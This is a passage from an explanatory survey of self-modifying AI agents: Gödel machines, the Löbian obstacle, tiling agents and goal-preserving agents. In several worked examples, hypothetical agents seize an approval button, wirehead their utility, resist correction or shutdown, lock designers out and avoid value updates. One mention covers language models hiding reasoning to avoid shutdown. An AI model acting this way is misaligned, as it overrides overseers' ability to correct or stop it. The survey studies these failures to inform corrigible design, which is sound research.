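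Axioms have similar protection. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change them only if the change is provably useful under the old axioms, for instance by adding a theorem that already follows from them. If the old axioms wrongly state that the person will stay at the button, the machine has no proof that planning for the person's absence would help, so it has no reason to correct the mistake.

These protections depend on the machine's judgement, because no part of its software is physically locked. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a safety rule inside such a program can never be unconditional. For example, switchprog can delete a line of code that forbids touching the button if the machine proves that deleting it raises utility. Unconditional protection has to come from outside the program, such as from a locked cover that the arm cannot open.

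The machine can also delete the proof searcher, and *2006* says that such a rewrite can be optimal by the machine's utility function. Schmidhuber remarks that in "certain uninteresting environments", the way to maximise reward is to become dumb. His example is a task that rewards repeating one pleasurable action as fast as possible, where thinking only wastes time.

The approval button turns an interesting environment into one of these. The person still has work for the machine to do, but the machine gets the maximum reward by holding down the button. If running the searcher reduces the reward by 0.1 per step, deleting it once the arm is in place adds 95 to the total reward over the remaining 950 steps. The machine will delete it if the axioms make interference sufficiently unlikely. If the person then cuts the wire at step 200, the arm will keep pressing the button for the remaining 800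 steps, because the machine no longer has the software to work out what else to do.

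## Proof-checking agents and trust in a rewritten successor

A Gödel machine may replace itself with new software that also searches for proofs and acts on them. To approve such a replacement, the machine has to prove that the new software will choose its later rewrites well, before those rewrites are known. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a simpler agent to find where such a proof fails.

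### A suggester, a checker and a fallback

Fallenstein and Soares's agent makes one observation o and chooses one action a. The action includes the state in which the agent leaves its own software, so rewriting itself and leaving itself unchanged are both ordinary actions. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of action a after observation o, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent needs a formal definition of this number for its proofs, but never has to calculate it.

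A fallback policy gives the agent a default action for every observation. A separate program, the suggester, looks for something better. Nobody has to trust it, because it must submit each proposed action a together with a proof that

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback action).

This inequality replaces the Gödel machine's target theorem. The agent carries out action a if the proof is valid in an axiom system T, and otherwise takes the fallback action.

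Suppose the agent runs the water plant and its fallback, worth 0.60, is to leave the pumps as they are. If T proves only true statements, even a broken or hostile suggester cannot make the agent take an action worth less than 0.60. The guarantee covers only utility, so when several actions may pass the check, a hostile suggester can propose the one that people would like least. Fallenstein and Soares recommend "do nothing" as a first fallback because it is unlikely to destroy the world, and they rely on the suggester to propose useful actions.

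The definition of EU also contains the agent's whole model of its environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that agents of this kind must assume prior probabilities for what they will observe and for whether their memory is reliable. Their proofs about the world are then no more reliable than statistical calculations from the same assumptions.

### Approving a successor of the same design

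Now suppose the proposed action installs a successor, which has its own suggester, its own fallback policy and an axiom system T′. The successor's next reading will show a healthy pump with probability 0.7 and a failing pump with probability 0.2. With the remaining probability of 0.1, the set-up breaks down, perhaps because somebody unplugs the computer, and the outcome is worth 0.3. The successor's fallback action is worth 0.7 if the pump is healthy and 0.5 if it is failing. If the successor only ever used its fallback, installing it would be worth

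0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.62,

which is more than 0.60. It remains to prove that the successor's actual choices will be at least as good as its fallback. By inspecting the successor's code, the agent can establish that one of two things will happen after any reading:

- The suggester fails, and the successor takes its fallback action.
- The suggester submits a valid proof in T′ that some other action is at least as good as the fallback, and the successor takes that action.

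If the suggester fails, there is nothing left to prove. If it succeeds, the agent knows only that T′ proves the action is good enough. To conclude that the action is good enough, the agent also needs the premise that whatever T′ proves is true. The designers relied on the same premise about T when they judged the original agent safe to build. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to approve its successor using the same argument that convinced its designers.

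The agent could avoid the premise by running the successor's suggester on every possible reading in advance and checking each proof itself. But a plant with 1,000 on-off sensors has about 10^301 possible readings, and the agent would have to do all of its successor's thinking before building it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term Vingean reflection for the more realistic problem, in which an agent must trust a future self whose decisions it cannot work out beforehand.

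### The Löbian obstacle

The obvious choice is to let the successor keep the same axioms, so that T′ = T. The premise then requires T to prove, for every statement A, "if T proves A, then A". When A is 0 = 1, this is equivalent to T's consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

Löb's theorem (1955) extends this to every statement. If T proves "if T proves A, then A", then T already proves A. The theorem follows from Gödel's. If T proves the conditional, then T with "not A" added as an axiom can prove that T does not prove A. This amounts to proving its own consistency, since "not A" contradicts T exactly when T proves A. The enlarged system must therefore be inconsistent, which means that T proves A. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already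 knows the answer".

In the agent's case, the statements have the form "this action is at least as good as the successor's fallback". If T could prove that each such statement is true whenever T proves it, then T would prove the statement for every reading and every action. T would therefore prove that the fallback is the worst possible policy, and the agent would accept any suggestion.

A standard system such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, avoids this because it does not prove the premise. But without the premise, the argument for the successor is incomplete, and the agent cannot use it to approve even a copy of itself with a slightly faster suggester. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. They called agents that approve highly similar successors "tiling" agents,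 after the repeating pattern that results.

One might loosen the checker so that a proof that A is provable permits the same actions as a proof of A. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* argues that this does not remove the difficulty. If a given string of symbols is not a proof of 0 = 1, a system can check this and prove it. If the string is such a proof, the system is inconsistent and proves everything. The system can formalize this reasoning, so it can prove that, for every string, it can prove that the string is not a proof of 0 = 1. It still cannot prove that no string is a proof of 0 = 1, because that would establish its own consistency.

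### The procrastination paradox

One way to give the agent the trust it lacks is to have it reason in a system with an axiom scheme asserting the system's own soundness. Logicians can construct such a system, but by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem using an argument that does not depend on the details of formal logic.

An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. Its utility is 1 if it ever presses the button and 0 if it never does. At each step it can press the button, which is its fallback, or wait and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that waiting again is just as good, which means that the button will still get pressed eventually. Assuming that whatever it proves is true, it concludes that waiting is as good as pressing, and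 it waits. The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button and its utility is 0.

An agent that uses ZFC cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox. A designer who removes the obstacle has to make sure the paradox does not return.

The example depends on the agent's indifference to timing. If a press at step t were worth 0.9^t, waiting one step would lower the achievable utility from 1 to 0.9, and the inequality would be false. A deadline would also help, because anyone could then check whether the agent had pressed the button. Without discounting or a deadline, the claim that the agent will eventually press the button can be false even though no observation at any finite time refutes it.

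### Seven rewrites

The simplest way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor a weaker system than its predecessor's. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ with the added axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same about T₁, and so on. These systems are all consistent if there is an inaccessible cardinal, a kind of very large infinite set, which logicians usually also assume to show that ZFC is consistent.

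An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the premise the argument needs. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent is down to T₀ and cannot use the argument again. Starting at T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand rewrites, but an agent that rewrites itself once a second would use them up in 17 minutes. The designer has to set the number of rewrites in advance, and each rewrite leaves the agent with a weaker theory for judging the next one.

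Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an endless sequence of consistent systems, each of which proves that the next is sound. But the systems are unsound, so the trust is misplaced. *Embedded Agency* says agents that trust their future selves without a reason tend to be consistent but unsound, and put off tasks forever.

### An endless sequence for statements that time can refute

Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, found a sequence whose systems are both endless in number and sound. The technical note describes joint work with Paul Christiano. It starts from Peano arithmetic and numbers all possible proofs, so that each proof has a code. The system Tₙ then has one extra axiom:

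If n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, a mechanical check settles the "if" part. T₅ can check that the number 5 does not encode a contradiction, and conclude that T₆ is consistent. T₆ does the same for T₇, and so on without end, provided that ZFC is consistent. None of the systems can prove the result for all n at once, because Peano arithmetic cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. This limitation is why they do not contradict Gödel's theorem.

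Fallenstein shows that the systems are consistent by first supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the first number that encodes a contradiction in ZFC. The extra axiom of Tₙ would then have no effect, so Tₙ would be ordinary Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ would add that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ would add that Tₙ₋₁ is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these systems are consistent, so it proves that T₀ is consistent if ZFC is not. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove that too, and would thereby prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. T₀ is therefore consistent as long as ZFC is. The later systems are also consistent, because a contradiction in one of them would contradict what the system before it proves.

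Each system proves only that the next is consistent, which is normally much weaker than proving it sound. But for some statements, consistency is enough. Suppose T₆ proves "at every time ℓ, the AI has not destroyed the world up to ℓ". If this were false, the AI would have destroyed the world by some particular time, and a finite calculation would show it. T₆ could then prove the result of that calculation, which would make it inconsistent. Since T₅ proves that T₆ is consistent, T₅ can prove the statement too. The same reasoning works for any statement of the form "for every ℓ, ψ holds at ℓ", where a computer can settle ψ at each ℓ. It does not work for "the button will get pressed eventually", because no finite calculation could show that this is false.

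With this sequence, an agent can justify an unlimited series of rewrites, as long as the property it has to preserve has the right form. Fallenstein and Soares show that a comparison of discounted utilities can also take this form. They replace "the new action is worth at least as much as the fallback" with a test at every pair of cut-off times. The utility the new action has produced by its cut-off, plus the most it could produce later, must be at least what the fallback has produced by its own cut-off. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, suppose the new action produces 0.5 per step and the fallback 0.6, for discounted totals of 5 and 6. If both cut-offs are at 22 steps, the new action could still match what the fallback has produced so far if every later step gave the maximum utility of 1. At 23 steps it could not, so a finite calculation would expose a false claim that the new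 action is at least as good.

It may be impossible to extend such an endless sequence to all statements. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) state in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that no algorithm can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong theories that are all "2-consistent" (a property stronger than consistency that every sound theory has) and each prove the next one 2-consistent. If each theory in a sound sequence trusted the next about all statements, each would prove the next 2-consistent, so no algorithm can list such a sequence.

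The construction solves a problem of trust between programs, but people still have to choose and define the property those programs preserve. Fallenstein's example requires a computable world and a formula for "the AI has not destroyed the world before time t" that a bounded calculation can settle. Suppose a designer's formula treats the world as destroyed if fewer than a billion people are alive. The agent could then satisfy the formula while keeping everyone permanently sedated. Each system in the sequence would trust the next to preserve the formula, and no successor would have a reason to correct it.

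### The dispute over Gödel machines

As a description of what a target theorem states, Schmidhuber's claim that it already covers all later rewrites is correct.

Fallenstein and Soares question whether a Gödel machine can find the proof it needs to rewrite itself. They describe the machine as a suggester–verifier agent whose fallback is to remain a suggester–verifier agent. This causes problems on both sides of the target theorem, which compares the expected utility of making the rewrite with that of continuing without it.

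If the new software will act on proofs from the same axioms the machine uses, the machine has to show that those proofs can be trusted, and it runs into the Löbian obstacle. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker axioms, as in the stack of seven, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this undesirable.

The machine must also assess its present software, which the new software has to beat. It cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the searcher might happen to use the contradiction to approve an excellent rewrite, perhaps even an optimal one. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot use the general argument to show that keeping the present software is strictly worse than switching.

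Fallenstein and Soares conclude that their proof "does not go through for Gödel machines", which is a narrower claim than that a Gödel machine can never prove a target theorem. Their objection rules out one general way of proving such a theorem, which is to treat the successor's later decisions as good because it will have proofs for them. A machine can use another method whenever it can calculate what the successor will do or put a limit on what waiting could achieve. Schmidhuber says it is easy to devise simple tasks and consistent axioms for which target theorems have short, trivial proofs, but he accepts that in some environments no target theorem is provable.

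The other route works in the approval button example from the Gödel machine. Suppose the robot's arm already rests on the button, 1,000 steps remain, and each approval is worth 3. A rewrite that holds the button down is worth 3,000. If the machine instead does honest work for one more step, it expects 0.3 from that step and can get at most 3 from each of the other 999, for a total of at most 2,997.3. The rewrite is therefore worth more whatever the searcher finds later, so the target theorem has a short proof that doesn't require trusting anybody's reasoning.

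Schmidhuber's example of a useful rewrite, doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, is harder to justify. A faster searcher reaches its next rewrite sooner, which helps only if that rewrite is good. If the axioms were unsound and the next rewrite were harmful, reaching it later would be better. A general proof that the speed-up helps therefore seems to need the self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out, though a machine with a short, predictable lifetime could calculate the result directly.

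The obstacle makes it hard for the machine to approve a successor that keeps reasoning, but does little to stop it from approving one that gives up reasoning to hold down a button.

### Limits on proof length and on foresight

A proof checker on a real machine has finite time and memory, so it can accept only proofs up to some limit of k symbols. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) presents a bounded version of Löb's theorem that still applies to such checkers when k is large enough.

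The paper applies the bounded theorem to a program that cooperates with another program if it finds a proof, within k symbols, that the other will cooperate. When the program plays against a copy of itself, such a proof would cause both to cooperate, so the statement that they cooperate is true if it has a short enough proof. The bounded theorem then implies that such a proof exists for large k, so both programs cooperate. In the button example, by contrast, a proof that the button will be pressed leads the agent not to press it, so trusting the proof makes its conclusion false.

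*Math for AI safety* (2026) lists an open problem about exactly how much the bounded argument lengthens proofs: given a k-symbol proof of "if A is provable, then A", how long can the shortest proof of A be? A bound with explicit constants would show at what proof lengths the obstacle starts to affect a particular machine.

Zhang and colleagues instead limit the simulation. Their self-inspecting program runs a copy of its code for at most T steps, evaluates the outcome and modifies itself accordingly. They accept that a consistent system cannot fully certify its successor, and ask only for "approximate successor trust" within those T steps. In an appendix, however, they repeat Schmidhuber's claim that one proof certifies all later rewrites, applying it to the version of their program that works like a Gödel machine.

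The weaker requirement is easier to meet, but it does not cover anything after step T. If T is 1,000, the program could approve a successor that runs the pumps too hard and destroys them at step 1,200. Zhang and colleagues concede that such a program gives up global optimality and approaches it only as T grows without limit. The self-improvement guarantees in *The Self-Improvement Problem* likewise hold only for a gate with finite proposals and bounded evaluation.

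### Trust without proof

Other researchers have looked for forms of self-trust that do not involve proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that revises its estimate of a quantity as it receives arguments, including ones that fall short of proof. Such an estimator would trust itself if it revised its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, even without seeing the argument. The paper describes this as plausible, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply, but does not prove it.

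*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and computer science, become inconsistent once an agent can form reflective sentences about itself. It proposes two replacement logics whose rules of belief avoid the inconsistency.

An agent could also avoid the Löbian obstacle by assigning probabilities to statements instead of proving them, since Löb's theorem does not hold for such an agent. But it may still face the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic logic by Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, which was meant to get around the Löbian obstacle, is subject to the paradox in almost the same form.

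Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. They define an agent as trusting its future self if it does not prefer to modify that self. Many agents fail this test. Suppose someone who can predict an agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if it would have paid the $10 on heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses money, so an ordinary agent refuses. Before the toss, however, being an agent that pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45, so the ordinary agent has a reason to rewrite itself.

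Demski and colleagues study agents that follow updateless decision theory, taking the action they would have wanted to commit to before observing anything. Such an agent pays the $10 and has no need to rewrite itself. The proof is easy if the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation. As long as the world responds only to the agent's outward behavior, any policy that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it. But because this agent makes all its decisions in that one calculation, it never has to trust a future decision.

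The harder case is an agent that chooses each action when the time comes, because it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, without remembering the other choice, and gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it is more than two-thirds sure that its other choice is red, it chooses red, even though it would gain by rewriting itself to choose green both times. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption.

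Under that and several other assumptions, the agent provably never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. In the model, a rewrite forces one particular later action. Forcing that action can be worth no more than the best combination of a present and a later action. The agent already expects its future self to achieve at least that value, so it gains nothing by rewriting itself.

That expectation is an assumption, which Demski and colleagues call Faith in Joint Argmax and admit is rather strong. The agent must know, or overestimate, how good its future self's action will be, though it need not know which action that is. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move. Without the assumption, the agent again has an incentive to interfere. If the best later action is worth 0.8 and the agent expects its future self to achieve only 0.7, it expects to gain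 0.1 by forcing that action. An earlier attempt, *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, relies on a related assumption about trust in future beliefs that it calls "emphatically false in general", though it may hold in a special case.

Demski and colleagues hope to support such assumptions with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit without limit. Logical induction doesn't yet fit their decision theory, because an updateless agent acts on its earliest beliefs. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, since it has done little computation by then.

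Even a complete theorem of this kind would protect whatever utility function the agent has. Demski and colleagues think the question of when people can justifiably trust an AI system is perhaps more important than the question of when the system can trust itself. In their theorems, the agent evaluates its future self by its own utility function and beliefs. People who evaluate the same system by the value they intended may have good reason to modify it even when its utility function and beliefs give it no reason to change.

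## Agents that can rewrite their own goals

A rewrite can change an agent's goal as well as how the agent pursues it. Everitt and colleagues study such changes in an agent that needs no proofs because it calculates the expected utility of every option exactly. Whether this agent keeps its goal depends on how it values the future after a rewrite.

### Actions that select the next policy or goal

In the usual set-up, an action affects only the environment. In this model, each action has two parts. One is a world action, such as a chess move. The other selects the policy that will choose the next action or, in a second version of the model, the agent's utility function at the next step. An agent can stay unchanged by selecting its current policy or utility function again.

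The agent selects a policy by name, and the name could be the text of a program. Some policies cannot have names, because a policy chooses among the names after every possible history, and there are always more ways to make those choices than there are names. However, one can always add a name for an optimal policy.

The agent can make any modification at any step. This exaggerates what a real machine could do, but a proof that such an agent avoids harmful changes also covers agents with fewer opportunities. A modification replaces one policy with another, with or without programming. A robot might plug itself into a terminal and patch its code, or a Mars rover might hit a rock that damages its computer.

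The paper's main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types its moves and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, which is also its utility. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always equals 1.

### Who judges and who acts

To decide whether to type the command, the agent has to value the future that would follow. Its design must settle two questions: whose utility function judges that future, the agent's present one or its later one, and whose policy acts in it. Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent:

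- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step.
- An ignorant agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions.
- A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but expects its later actions to come from the policies it will actually have by then.

Let u and π be the agent's present utility function and policy, and u′ and π′ the ones it selects for the next step. The value of an action is the expected value of

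hedonistic: u′ + γV(π)

ignorant: u + γV(π)

realistic: u + γV(π′)

Here V is the value of all later steps, calculated by the same rule.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the chess agent scores 0.6 per step on average, for a total of 6. If it types the command, every move becomes equally good by its new utility function, and its average score falls to 0.05, for a total of 0.5. Counting from the step after the command, the three agents value their options as follows:

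| Agent | Utility function that judges | Policy that acts | Keep the goal | Set utility to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later | Present or later | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Present | Later | 6 | 0.5 |

### Three theorems

The hedonistic agent types the command because, by the first theorem, always selecting the constant utility function 1 is an optimal policy for it. This yields the highest possible total utility, 1/(1 − γ), whatever happens in the world. The result is the same if the agent correctly predicts how its later self will act. The theorem doesn't determine what the agent does afterwards. It may care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop, or it may not care whether anyone switches it off.

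The second theorem concerns the ignorant agent, which assigns equal value to two policies that take the same world actions and differ only in one self-modification. It has no reason to type the command or avoid it, so it may lose 5.5 units of value by accident. The rover has the same problem with the rock if it treats damage to its computer as irrelevant to its later driving. Designers who assume that actions affect only the environment will typically build an ignorant agent.

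The realistic agent does not change its utility function. The third theorem states that if its initial policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally by the initial utility function, on the path the agent actually follows.

The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and is considering a new policy that would act suboptimally after some possible percept. Keeping the initial policy would be strictly better after that percept and at least as good after every other. Every percept has a positive probability in this model, so the new policy has a strictly lower expected value. An optimal agent will therefore not select it. The policy it selects must act optimally at the next step, and the same argument then applies to that policy.

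Suppose the chess agent's opponent makes one reply with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01. A new program plays perfectly after the common reply but loses 3 units of value after the rare one. Selecting it lowers expected value by 0.9 × 0.01 × 3 = 0.027, which is enough to rule it out. But a program that never opens with the king's pawn can still be selected even if it plays badly in positions that arise only from that opening, since the agent will never reach them.

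Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had proved the weaker result that an agent will not modify itself if it only does so for a strict improvement. This is also true of ignorant agents, which see no improvement in any modification. The newer theorem shows that a realistic agent's changes are harmless however it breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues call the agent's good performance "nearly tautological" because its value function and their performance measure are both expected utility under the initial utility function.

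### Omohundro's argument and its exceptions

The third theorem formalises an argument that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2009) makes informally in *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference transcript. If an arsonist gave a book-loving agent the goal of burning books, the agent would work against what it had valued. An agent that foresees this will protect its utility function. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that a chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

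The argument works only if the agent predicts how a new goal would change its behavior and judges the result by its present goal. The ignorant agent doesn't predict this change, and the hedonistic agent doesn't use its present goal to judge the result.

The theorem also assumes modification independence, meaning that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about future percepts depend on which modifications it has made. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* divides this assumption into three conditions for an agent with a stored reward function. The function must not directly affect the rest of the world, it must not give the agent information about what will happen, and the agent's rewards must depend on the state of the world and not on the stored function.

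Omohundro describes three exceptions to goal preservation, and each breaks one of these conditions. An agent whose utility is how long its stored function equals zero will change that function, since its utility depends on the function itself. A function that takes up a lot of storage affects the world by using resources, so the agent may delete parts it doesn't expect to need. In a conflict, an agent may adopt the goal of taking revenge even when that leaves it worse off. It may then reveal this goal to deter a rival, which works because the rival responds to it.

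Threats and payments can also lead an agent to change its goals. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a very poor system might accept payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system would rather keep some of its original goals than be destroyed. In the chess example, the old utility function assigns 2 to the new goal and 0 to destruction, so the agent prefers the new goal.

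### Is it irrational to drop a goal?

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper, disputes that rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time, because it pursues the old goal until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards.

A critic in an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* gives the counterexample of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic says she acts irrationally if she decides not to press it, because she still has the goal at that moment and keeping it is a necessary means to painting the wall blue.

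Whether Marian makes a mistake by leaving the button alone depends on how her aim is formally defined. It is a mistake if she values the future by the goal she has on the first day, but not if she counts only failures to meet whatever goal she has at the time. Another participant notes that an agent maximising value under the second definition would adopt very easy goals, as the hedonistic agent does. One of the paper's authors replies that the argument is not about hedonistic agents, and is meant to show only that changing goals would not be instrumentally irrational, not to predict that AI systems will do so.

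The paper is right that being rational does not by itself determine whether an agent keeps its goal. The hedonistic and realistic chess agents both maximise their value functions perfectly, yet the hedonistic agent discards its goal while the realistic one keeps it. A designer who wants an agent to keep its goal has to choose a value function that leads it to do so.

### An optimal first policy

When the first policy is optimal, a rewrite in this model can at best leave expected utility unchanged. Everitt and colleagues mention rewrites that save computing time, but their model puts no penalty on computing time. An agent that could benefit from self-improvement starts below the optimum, and the theorem doesn't cover it.

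Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent whose initial policy has an expected utility at most ε below the best possible. By step t, its expected loss from then on can be as large as

ε/γ^(t−1),

up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

Discounting causes this growth. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the permitted error ε is 0.1. The agent earns 1 per step for 44 steps, then adopts a policy that earns nothing forever. At the first step, the expected loss is 0.9^44 × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the permitted error. At step 45 the loss is 10, which is everything the agent could still have earned. With γ = 0.99, the same ε permits this switch after 688 steps. If an agent cannot modify itself and its policy stays within 0.1 of the best at every step, its loss never exceeds 0.1.

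Mistaken knowledge does not cause this kind of decline. If a perfect optimiser's utility function is wrong by up to ε per step, the 2ε limit from the transfer condition still holds, however often the agent rewrites itself. For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 1 out of a possible 10. If its probabilities for each next percept are instead off by up to 0.05, the bound on the loss is about 6.2, which is much larger but also does not grow over time.

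These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent will decline this way. They also assume that people cannot correct the agent. They show that a small optimisation error is enough to remove the guarantee, even for an agent that starts with exactly the right utility function.

### Preserving a mistake

The third theorem holds whether or not the initial utility function captures what people want. Everitt and colleagues tacitly assume that it does. If it doesn't, a realistic agent preserves the mistake, just as a Gödel machine would.

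Suppose the designers of the chess agent wanted a practice partner that lets beginners win most games, but rewarded it for winning. The corrected agent would score 0.2 per step by the original utility function, for a total of 2, while the uncorrected agent expects 6. If the agent can lock the designers out by spending n steps scoring nothing, doing so is worthwhile as long as 0.9^n × 6 is more than 2. The agent could therefore spend up to 10 steps at a discount factor of 0.9, or 109 at 0.99. This resistance follows from how the realistic agent values the future, not from the theorem, whose model contains no designers who could change the agent. *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the point to human oversight. If the people who enforce a goal stand in the agent's way, it has an incentive to change how they enforce it.

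Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, gives three reasons people may need to change an agent's goal. They may have specified it badly, as when optimising for user approval made language models flatter their users. The agent may have learned the wrong goal from a correct specification, or people's wishes may have changed. A realistic agent has the same reason to resist the change in all three cases.

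An example in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* reverses the earlier ranking of ignorant and realistic agents. A robot in a grid world should collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Passing a user corrects the function, and standing on certain tiles lets the robot change it directly. An agent that maximises whatever reward it receives changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. A realistic agent, which foresees how a changed function would affect its later behavior, avoids the user and collects rocks. An ignorant agent, which ignores this effect, has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets the correction on its way and collects diamonds as intended.

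The ignorant agent's indifference thus leaves it open to both correction and accidents. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* concludes that the better design depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting users change it. A designer might also make this choice without noticing. The paper suggests that some versions of SARSA, a learning algorithm that values an action by what the agent actually does next, may naturally take changes to the reward function into account, while Q-learning, which assumes that the best available action will follow, may ignore them.

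Realistic agents may also stop learning what people value. Suppose a household robot's utility function initially rewards tidy rooms, and its designers revise the function after each conversation with its owner. The next revision might reward leaving the owner's papers on the floor. That would make the rooms less tidy, which the current function rates as worse, so the robot has a reason to avoid the conversation. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a realistic agent will want to turn itself into a non-learning agent if learning changes its utility function. Value-learning designs try to avoid this by keeping one fixed utility function and treating what people say as evidence about it.

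Exploration is vulnerable for a similar reason. Suppose a designer makes the chess agent play a random move 5% of the time, and random moves score 0.1 on average instead of 0.6. The agent's expected total falls from 6 to 5.75, so it believes it would gain 0.25 by deleting the random moves. It would keep any exploration it considered worthwhile. But designers add random exploration because an agent's beliefs about untried actions may otherwise stay wrong, as AIXI's can.

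*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes another way an agent can lose the capacity for correction, even if it does not defend its goal. A modification that improves the agent's present performance can also make it worse at learning. For instance, an agent that keeps enlarging the range of patterns it can represent may eventually be unable to generalise from a limited number of corrections to new cases.

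### A goal that accepts updates

Simple penalties and rewards do not reliably make an agent accept correction. In Hudson's example, an agent heads for a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. If its designers punish it for refusing, it first detours to press a button that blocks such requests. If they reward it for complying, it tries to provoke requests.

Hudson instead proposes letting the agent refuse any update without penalty, then giving it a new goal. The reward for each action is the long-run value the agent predicts under its original goal if it were to refuse updates, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. The agent maximizes only the reward for its current action, so it gains nothing by protecting its goal for later.

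Suppose the original goal gives a value of 8 to going straight to the target while refusing updates, 7 to making the detour, and 5 to going straight while accepting updates. With a bonus of 0.1, the new goal gives these rewards:

| Route | Refuse updates | Accept updates |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the target | 8 | 8.1 |
| Detour to the button | 7 | 7.1 |

The agent goes straight to the target and accepts updates. It has no reason to make the detour because refusing an update would achieve the same thing without one. Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal accepts updates and, under certain conditions, pursues the original goal as well as the original agent would until an update request arrives. In experiments, giving language models a version of the method in their prompts greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid shutdown.

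This shows that an agent can pursue a goal capably without defending it, but the designers have to specify which channels may deliver updates, and blocking a channel must leave the agent at least slightly worse off. The agent chooses its other actions by the original goal until somebody corrects it. If that goal leads the agent to make an irreversible mistake, the correction may come too late.

### Safety property or multiplier

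There is a good case for calling stability a safety property. It rules out the hedonistic agent's constant utility function and the ignorant agent's careless self-damage. If the initial utility function meets the transfer condition for every policy, an optimal realistic agent stays within 2ε of the best achievable intended value through any number of rewrites. People then need to get only the initial utility function right and don't have to check each new version of the agent.

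The opposing answer is that stability only multiplies the initial choice, since it makes a bad goal last as long as a good one. Let p be the probability that the initial goal is good. A perfectly stable agent keeps a good goal with probability p and is otherwise stuck with a bad one. Now suppose the agent accepts changes. People replace a bad goal with a good one with probability q, while accidents or meddling spoil a good goal with probability d. This agent ends up with a good goal with probability

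p(1 − d) + (1 − p)q,

which is better than p whenever (1 − p)q is greater than pd.

If q is 0.5 and d is 0.02, accepting changes is better when p is below about 0.96. For example, accepting them raises the chance of a good goal from 90% to 93.2% when p is 0.90, but lowers it from 99% to 97.5% when p is 0.99.

Each answer is correct under different conditions, but the multiplier view seems more relevant to designers who are unsure that they have specified the right goal. They can make a correctable agent stable once they are more confident in its goal, but the reverse would be much harder because a stable agent would have a reason to resist that change too.

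## Agents that are part of the world they model

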